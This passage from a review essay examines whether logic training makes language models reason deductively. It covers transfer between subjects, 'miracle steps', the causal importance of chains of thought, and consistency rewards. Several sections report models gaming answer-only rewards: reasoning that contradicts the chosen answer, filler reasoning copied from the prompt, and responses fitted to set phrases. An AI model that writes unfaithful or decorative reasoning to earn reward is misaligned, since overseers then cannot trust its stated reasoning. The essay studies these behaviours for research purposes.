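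Marchiafava and colleagues conclude that learning such proofs doesn't improve reasoning in general. But they don't report testing whether the models got better at the proofs themselves. If the models didn't, they had no new skill to transfer. The training data also lacked the variety that Morishita and colleagues considered necessary. Every problem used only the letters *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the conclusion always followed from the premises, and a program translated the steps. A model could learn to reproduce the wording of these proofs without learning when an inference is valid. The result is therefore good evidence against this training method, but much weaker evidence against logic training in general.

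### Logic to mathematics, but not the reverse

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Domains Interact* that transfer was weak mainly in the other direction, from other subjects to logic. They trained copies of the base model Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, each on 5,000 problems from mathematics, science, knights-and-knaves logic or a mixture of puzzles. Each table cell shows accuracy at the first and last training steps.

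| Trained on | MATH-500 | GPQA (science) | Knights and knaves | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40.6% → 66.3% | 10.7% → 19.6% | 21.3% → 30.3% | 2.1% → 5.9% |
| Science | 41.8% → 62.6% | 9.6% → 36.9% | 22.3% → 25.9% | 1.5% → 3.9% |
| Logic | 36.4% → 60.6% | 8.1% → 21.5% | 21.1% → 97.7% | 2.8% → 6.2% |
| Puzzles | 40.2% → 58.4% | 10.7% → 29.2% | 20.1% → 32.9% | 2.3% → 29.0% |

Logic training raised the mathematics score almost as much as mathematics training did, but probably not because the two subjects share so much deduction. Any RL that taught the base model to finish and present an answer could have raised its scores, since it could evidently already solve many more problems than its starting scores suggest. Ren and colleagues measured 70.8% on MATH-500 for the same base model without further training, which is higher than all four final scores here. The science result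 has the same weakness, since the model still scored 21.5% after logic training, below the 25% expected from guessing.

A separate experiment in the same study also counts against a distinct benefit from logic training. Training on logic before mathematics gave a mathematics score of 82.9%, compared with 82.8% for training on mathematics alone. Training on logic before science gave a science score of 38.1%, compared with 38.3% for science alone. Later training on the subject itself provided any benefit that logic training had given.

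The poor transfer into logic is more informative. Knights-and-knaves puzzles require no specialist knowledge, only working out from what each person says who is lying and who is telling the truth. If training on five thousand mathematics problems taught general deduction, it should have helped a great deal with these puzzles, but accuracy on them rose by only nine points. Yang and colleagues suggest that the base model had seen much more mathematics than logic in pretraining. If so, RL on almost anything could bring out its mathematical skills, while unfamiliar puzzles would need direct practice. This explanation fits the view that RL mostly makes existing abilities more reliable.

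### Deeper problems are not new subjects

A model can learn to solve longer problems of one kind without getting better at any other kind. In an extreme case, the SFT model in ScaleLogic nearly mastered the logic problems while its other scores collapsed. Success on longer problems is evidence that a model isn't just applying a fixed template, but it doesn't show that the model can recognise the same inference in a physics question.

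After RL, models often improve on problems deeper than those in training, within limits. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on problems up to depth 14, it scored 40% at depth 28, where guessing would score 25%. Its accuracy fell to chance at about three times the training depth, even with a limit of 32,768 tokens to keep answers from being cut off. Maniparambil and colleagues found improvements on larger puzzle grids, and Kabra and colleagues found them on questions with more steps than any in training.

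*SATQuest* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) varies problem size, problem type and wording separately. Each task starts from a formula made of clauses such as "*x*₁ or not *x*₂ or *x*₃". A model might have to find truth values that satisfy every clause, or a smallest set of clauses that cannot all be true together. The same formula can appear in mathematical notation, in a computer file format, or as a story about which cookies would make each friend happy.

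RL improved performance on the tasks it targeted and on formulas with more variables than in training. Transfer between types of task varied with the type the model had practised. Transfer between formats remained limited, which counts most against the claim that RL teaches general deduction. Zhao and colleagues changed only how the formula looked, so the logic and the correct answer stayed the same. A model may therefore handle larger formulas in familiar notation but still have trouble with the same problem phrased in terms of cookies.

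### Why the studies disagree

The studies of transfer to other subjects differ in almost every respect that could affect the result.

| Study | Starting model | Training | Distant test and measure | Check on answer format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morishita and colleagues | Llama 3.1, up to 70B | SFT, varied deductions | Mathematics and code, benchmark scores | Examples in most prompts |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, released | RL, invented properties | Mathematics and science, average accuracy | Format-only and random rewards |
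| Maniparambil and colleagues | OLMo3-7B, after SFT | SFT, then RL, on puzzles | Olympiad mathematics, pass@32 | RL compared with puzzle SFT |
| Kabra and colleagues | Small released models | RL, invented worlds | Real-world questions, F1 | Format-only rewards |
| Cao and colleagues | Released 8B models | SFT, symbolic tasks | Ordinary language, accuracy | Second model judged answers |
| Marchiafava and colleagues | Qwen2, 1.5B and 7B | SFT, uniform proofs | Mathematics, code and general knowledge, accuracy | Count of missing answers |
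| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B base model | RL, liar puzzles | Mathematics and science, accuracy | None |

Differences in the training text probably explain much of the conflict. RL lets a model develop longer solutions in its own style, while SFT on brief, uniform proofs can replace the model's usual approach with one that suits only those proofs. But two groups reported gains in mathematics after SFT on other kinds of text. Morishita and colleagues used varied examples and took steps to limit forgetting, while Maniparambil and colleagues used puzzle solutions that showed a stronger model's search for an answer.

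The starting model also affects how we should interpret a gain. The 10.7-point gain in ScaleLogic is more persuasive than the 24-point gain from knights-and-knaves puzzles, because Qwen3-4B already answered 84% of MATH-500 correctly and format rewards did not improve it further. The choice of measure matters too, since the same models can rank differently on pass@32 and average accuracy.

ScaleLogic therefore gives the best evidence that practice in deduction can help with other subjects, at least in Qwen3 models. It is less clear whether deduction itself carries over. Training on logic also teaches a model to consider more cases and keep working until it has checked them, and rewarding correct answers reinforces these habits along with deduction. To separate the two, researchers could use RL to train the same model for the same number of steps on a task that requires equally long, careful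 work but little deduction, such as finding every match in a large table. If mathematics improved just as much, the benefit would come mainly from the working habits. If logic training improved mathematics more, particularly on problems where the original model had drawn invalid conclusions, that would be much stronger evidence that the model had learned to deduce.

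## Do the steps a trained model writes support its answer?

Researchers can also look for deduction directly by examining the steps a model writes. A correct answer is weak evidence that those steps are sound. Crossing out the two 6s in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but the same method wrongly turns 26/64 into 2/4. RLVR would give full reward to the first calculation.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, use this fraction to illustrate one of six kinds of flawed solution. They trained a Qwen3-4B base model by rewarding correct answers, and four annotators then analysed mathematics solutions in which it had reached the correct answer. The most common flaw, with 34 of 131 cases, was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by *x* without ruling out zero. This is often just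 a gap in rigour that a human contestant might also leave. The 21 "miracle steps" are harder to excuse, because in these the model wrote confused or failed work and then suddenly produced the correct result.

To find out where such results came from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. Sixty-four random guesses at an AIME answer would include the right one 6% of the time. The model evidently had information about many answers before it wrote anything, and Mang and colleagues suspect it had memorised some of them in pretraining.

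They then trained a model with a reward for the whole solution, graded against a rubric for each problem. Miracle steps fell by 71%. The share of AIME 2024 problems with at least one sound and correct solution in 1,024 attempts rose to 62.6%, from 26.7% for the model trained on answers. That earlier model had reached the correct answer on 57.9% of the problems, but it had no sound solution for more than half of those. CoT-Pass@K addresses the same problem by checking the chain of thought as well as the answer.

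A model can also write correct steps and then give an answer they don't support. Qwen3-8B was asked which film's director was born first, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*. It correctly established that the director of *Moonstruck* was born earlier, then answered *Please Give*. For *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026), annotators checked 2,598 answers to questions like this one, with all the necessary evidence in the prompt. In 145 responses, the evidence supported every step, but the steps addressed a different question or didn't establish the answer given. The paper's figures also imply that at least 200 of the 2,114 correct answers had some flaw in the reasoning. Existing fine-tuning methods improved the support for individual steps but made the steps as a whole less likely to establish the answer.

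### Does the answer depend on the steps?

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured two properties of a chain of thought. Causal importance is how far the model's answer depends on the steps. To measure it, they cut the reasoning short after the first *k* of its *T* tokens and recorded *p<sub>k</sub>*, the probability that the model then gave to its eventual answer. They compared this with the probability after the full reasoning:

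$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}\big(p_k \,\|\, p_T\big)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of distance that is zero when the two probabilities are equal. If a model gives its answer a probability of 95% from the first token to the last, causal importance is zero. If the probability is 5% for the first half of the reasoning and 95% from then on, causal importance is about 0.25 (using natural logarithms). If the jump comes after the first tenth instead, causal importance is only about 0.05, even though the answer depended entirely on those early steps. Low causal importance can therefore mean that the steps didn't affect the answer or that they affected it early.

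The second property, sufficiency, is whether another model can recover the answer from the steps alone. Yu and colleagues removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. A solution counts as sufficient if GPT-4o-mini reaches the same answer both times. A vague plan fails this test. An explicit calculation can pass even if it is false, so sufficiency doesn't imply validity.

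When the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B was trained with GRPO on 40 separate tasks, such as ciphers, matrix operations and small Sudokus, the causal importance of its reasoning fell on 19 tasks and the sufficiency of its reasoning fell on 17. In an extreme case, Llama-3.2-3B learned to fill its reasoning on a number puzzle with the words "reasoning process here", copied from the prompt.

To test whether the models needed their steps, Yu and colleagues repeated the training with models that answered directly, without any reasoning. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the models that answered directly did better by an average of 5 percentage points. On the other tasks, the models that reasoned did better by 18 points. This is good evidence that the steps with low scores on both measures mostly did not help the models reach their answers. RLVR put no pressure on the model to improve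 those steps, because it could earn the reward without them.

On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, however, RLVR raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. So rewarding only the answer can also improve the steps when a model needs those steps to find the answer.

A small amount of SFT before RLVR also helped. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks on which both scores had ended near zero and fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by o3-mini, leaving out the final answers. They then applied RLVR, and the table shows the approximate scores afterward.

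| Examples used for SFT | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without SFT and reached roughly 50–63% with the larger SFT sets. Two examples can hardly teach a model a new form of inference. More likely, they showed it what useful steps look like, so it produced some for RLVR to reinforce. When Yu and colleagues instead added either score to the RLVR reward, both scores rose but accuracy stayed about the same, so clearer steps don't always produce better answers.

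### How can a model learn to skip its own steps?

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, produced decorative steps on purpose by training very small networks to predict the next token, as in SFT. Each example was a calculation with one intermediate step, such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96. (The arithmetic wraps around at 97, so −1 becomes 96.)

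They then corrupted some of the examples. In one run, they changed a number in the question 1% of the time and the first number of the middle step 10% of the time, but left the final answer unchanged. On this data, a network can be right about 90% of the time if it calculates the answer from the middle step, and about 99% of the time if it ignores that step and calculates from the question.

The network first based its answer on the middle step, reaching about 90% accuracy, then switched to using the question and reached about 99%. After the switch, it still wrote the middle step, but replacing that step with a random one hardly changed its answer. Between these phases, the network compared the two methods and, if they gave different answers, assigned nearly equal probability to every possible answer. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a simple form of self-checking.

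With clean data, the networks kept using the middle step, although skipping it would have been just as accurate. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a bias toward simpler rules, since getting the answer from the middle step takes one operation and getting it directly from the question takes two. When they made the question harder, the network began skipping the step only at a higher level of data corruption.

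Something similar could happen in ordinary SFT. Developers often keep any machine-written solution whose final answer is correct, and the miracle steps show that some of these solutions contain faulty reasoning. A model trained on such solutions for long enough could learn that the question predicts the answer better than the steps do. But the experiment used random substitutions rather than real mistakes, and its toy networks had no pretraining or RL, so it can't show how common the effect is in large models.

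### Are the steps valid?

A step can influence the answer and still be wrong. *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces FineLogic, an evaluation that applies three tests to each step of a logic proof. A step is valid if it follows from its premises, relevant if a later step uses its conclusion, and atomic if it applies only one rule of inference. GPT-4.1-mini judged validity and atomicity, and it was more than 98% accurate on both in a manual check of 200 steps.

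The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,700 problems with solutions written either in ordinary language or in one of three symbolic forms. In the most complete symbolic form, solutions defined their symbols and translated every fact before starting the proof. The table shows the share of solutions in which every step passed each test. The original models, before fine-tuning, and DeepSeek-R1 were given worked examples in the prompt.

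| Model | SFT solutions | All valid | All relevant | All atomic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 4.5% | 17.4% | 1.6% |
| | Ordinary language | 40.9% | 8.5% | 13.0% |
| | Full symbolic form | 35.0% | 15.4% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 10.1% | 35.1% | 2.6% |
| | Ordinary language | 27.6% | 5.4% | 8.5% |
| | Full symbolic form | 35.3% | 9.1% | 19.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 13.1% | 33.8% | 5.7% |

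SFT made fully valid proofs much more common, which wouldn't happen if it taught the models only to guess the answer. Training on symbolic solutions also made the models take smaller steps. But both kinds of SFT made the models write more steps that didn't help prove the answer. Such steps don't necessarily show a failure of deduction, because a search for a proof can include valid inferences that turn out to be useless.

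Some of the improvement probably came from learning the expected format. DeepSeek-R1 solved 77% of the problems on FLD, the main test set, but only 13% of its solutions passed the validity test at every step. It had not been trained on proofs in this format, while the fine-tuned models were trained on thousands of examples. The test is also very strict for long proofs, because a single invalid step fails the whole solution.

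Zhou and colleagues conclude that SFT induces genuine logical reasoning, partly because accuracy held up on proofs longer than those in training, but the results on the longest proofs give this little support. Llama trained on ordinary language solved 89.5% of FLD problems with up to three steps but 46.0% of those with 16 to 19. Half of the statements in each group are provable and half are disprovable, so a model that always answered "proved" would score 50%. On the longest proofs, Llama did better after symbolic training, scoring up to 62.5%, but Qwen did worse, scoring at most 45.0% compared with 52.5% after training on ordinary language.

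FineLogic also uses probes to look for information about the proof in a model's internal activity. SFT hardly changed how early a probe could detect the final answer, so the models hadn't simply learned to guess sooner. After training on ordinary language, Llama's score for identifying which steps were already derivable rose from 32.0 to 51.5, but Qwen's rose only from 43.3 to 44.3. SFT may therefore have taught Llama something that Qwen already represented. For RLVR, Bangera and Gupta concluded that training changes a model's outputs rather than how it represents arithmetic mistakes.

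RLVR can nevertheless make the written steps more coherent. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) had language models classify the errors in solutions to GSM8K problems before and after RLVR. The steps fitted together better afterwards, particularly on problems the model had newly learned to solve. But coherence doesn't establish validity, because steps can be consistent with one another and still rest on a misreading of the question.

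### Rewarding agreement between the reasoning and the answer

Multiple-choice questions make it especially easy to earn a reward without sound reasoning. In *CLARITY*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions from Chinese law exams. Accuracy rose, but the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the chosen answer also rose, from 7% to 31%. The model might, for example, reject option B in its reasoning and then choose it. Even among correct answers, 23% had reasoning that didn't match the answer.

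Their remedy, also called CLARITY, uses a second 7B model to list the options the reasoning supports. The model in training loses reward if this list differs from its answer or if the reasoning reaches no clear conclusion. The second model needs little knowledge of law, because it only has to recognise statements such as "option A is correct". The next table also shows results on medical exam questions.

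| Qwen2.5-7B | Law, correct | Law, correct and consistent | Medicine, correct | Medicine, correct and consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 29.3% | 28.5% | 49.4% | 42.5% |
| Ordinary RL | 58.5% | 45.0% | 63.6% | 57.8% |
| CLARITY | 56.4% | 54.4% | 66.2% | 63.3% |

Averaged over the two subjects, CLARITY raised the share of correct and consistent answers by 7.5 points compared with ordinary RL, but raised plain accuracy by only 0.2 points. It mainly made the reasoning match answers the model could already choose. Experts who read 50 responses in each subject rated CLARITY's reasoning slightly more correct, at 3.5 out of 5 compared with 3.3.

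Training results depend heavily on how the program checks that the reasoning agrees with the answer. Lin and colleagues also tried a rule-based reward that searched the reasoning for set phrases. The model learned to write short responses in a fixed format that matched the phrases. Its accuracy on exam questions fell by 11.4%, and it hardly improved on open-ended questions. A 1.5B model was also a poor checker. It detected only 40% of inconsistencies, and training with it encouraged superficial reasoning. The full method avoids some of these problems by first using 500 examples to teach the model to discuss each option, then dropping the format requirement when the consistency check begins.

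A model's wrong answers can also agree with its reasoning, as 840 of 922 did on the law questions after training with CLARITY. Rewarding agreement makes it easier to see why a model chose an answer, but whether its argument is valid still has to be checked separately.

### Could the model be reasoning without writing it down?

A model might deduce the answer inside the network and write something else, in which case poor written steps wouldn't show that it had failed to reason. The small networks trained by Wang and colleagues did this. After they stopped using the middle step, they still calculated the answer from the question, and more accurately than before. The very deep networks of Vompa and Tammet solved logic problems without writing any steps.

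Steps that don't affect the answer are therefore not evidence of pattern matching, and the drop in the steps' causal importance after RLVR doesn't show that training damaged the model's ability to deduce. But this doesn't establish that the model deduced the answer internally. A model that gets the right answer without using its steps might have applied a general rule, recalled the answer or taken a shortcut, and distinguishing these requires testing it on changed problems. Hidden reasoning is also limited in length because each token passes through a fixed number of layers, whereas written steps let the model reuse earlier results.

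Even a model that uses its steps may not use all of them. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracked the probability of the final answer as reasoning models wrote. The answer usually settled abruptly, often in a single step, well before the reasoning ended. Stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little effect on performance. The later steps were therefore unnecessary for the answer, though the earlier ones may have been essential.

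*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) found that only a small share of steps had a causal effect on the answer, and that these were often mixed in with steps that had none. Its method is approximate and can miss some of the ways a step affects the answer. Redundant steps are especially difficult for any test of this kind. If a solution derives the same result in two ways, removing either derivation may change nothing, even though removing both would make the model fail.

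### Which measure answers which question?

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes the validity of a chain of thought from its faithfulness, meaning whether it reflects how the model reached the answer. It argues that validity is better evidence of reasoning ability and recommends checking it mechanically where possible, for example with a proof checker. The measures above differ in whether they test validity or faithfulness.

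| Measure | What a high score shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Validity of each step | The written inferences are sound | The answer may not follow from them or depend on them |
| Causal importance | Cutting the steps short changes the answer | The steps may be false |
| Sufficiency | A reader can recover an answer from the steps | The steps may be invalid or unused |
| Agreement | The reasoning endorses the chosen answer | Both may be wrong |

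Deductive consistency measures whether later intermediate results are correct, so it can miss an invalid inference that leads to a correct result.

A model could score well on all of these tests and still reason only in familiar settings. It might have learned to write valid proofs about pumps, and to rely on them, without recognising the same inference in a contract. To test for general deduction, researchers would have to measure whether the steps are valid and how much they affect the answer, before and after training, on problems with new subjects, wording or rules. If a problem specified a week of 97 days, for example, they could check whether the model wrote 97 in its steps and whether its answer changed when the number did. FineLogic's validity tests could be part of such an experiment, but Zhou and colleagues report only overall averages, which don't show whether the steps stay valid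 as problems become less familiar.
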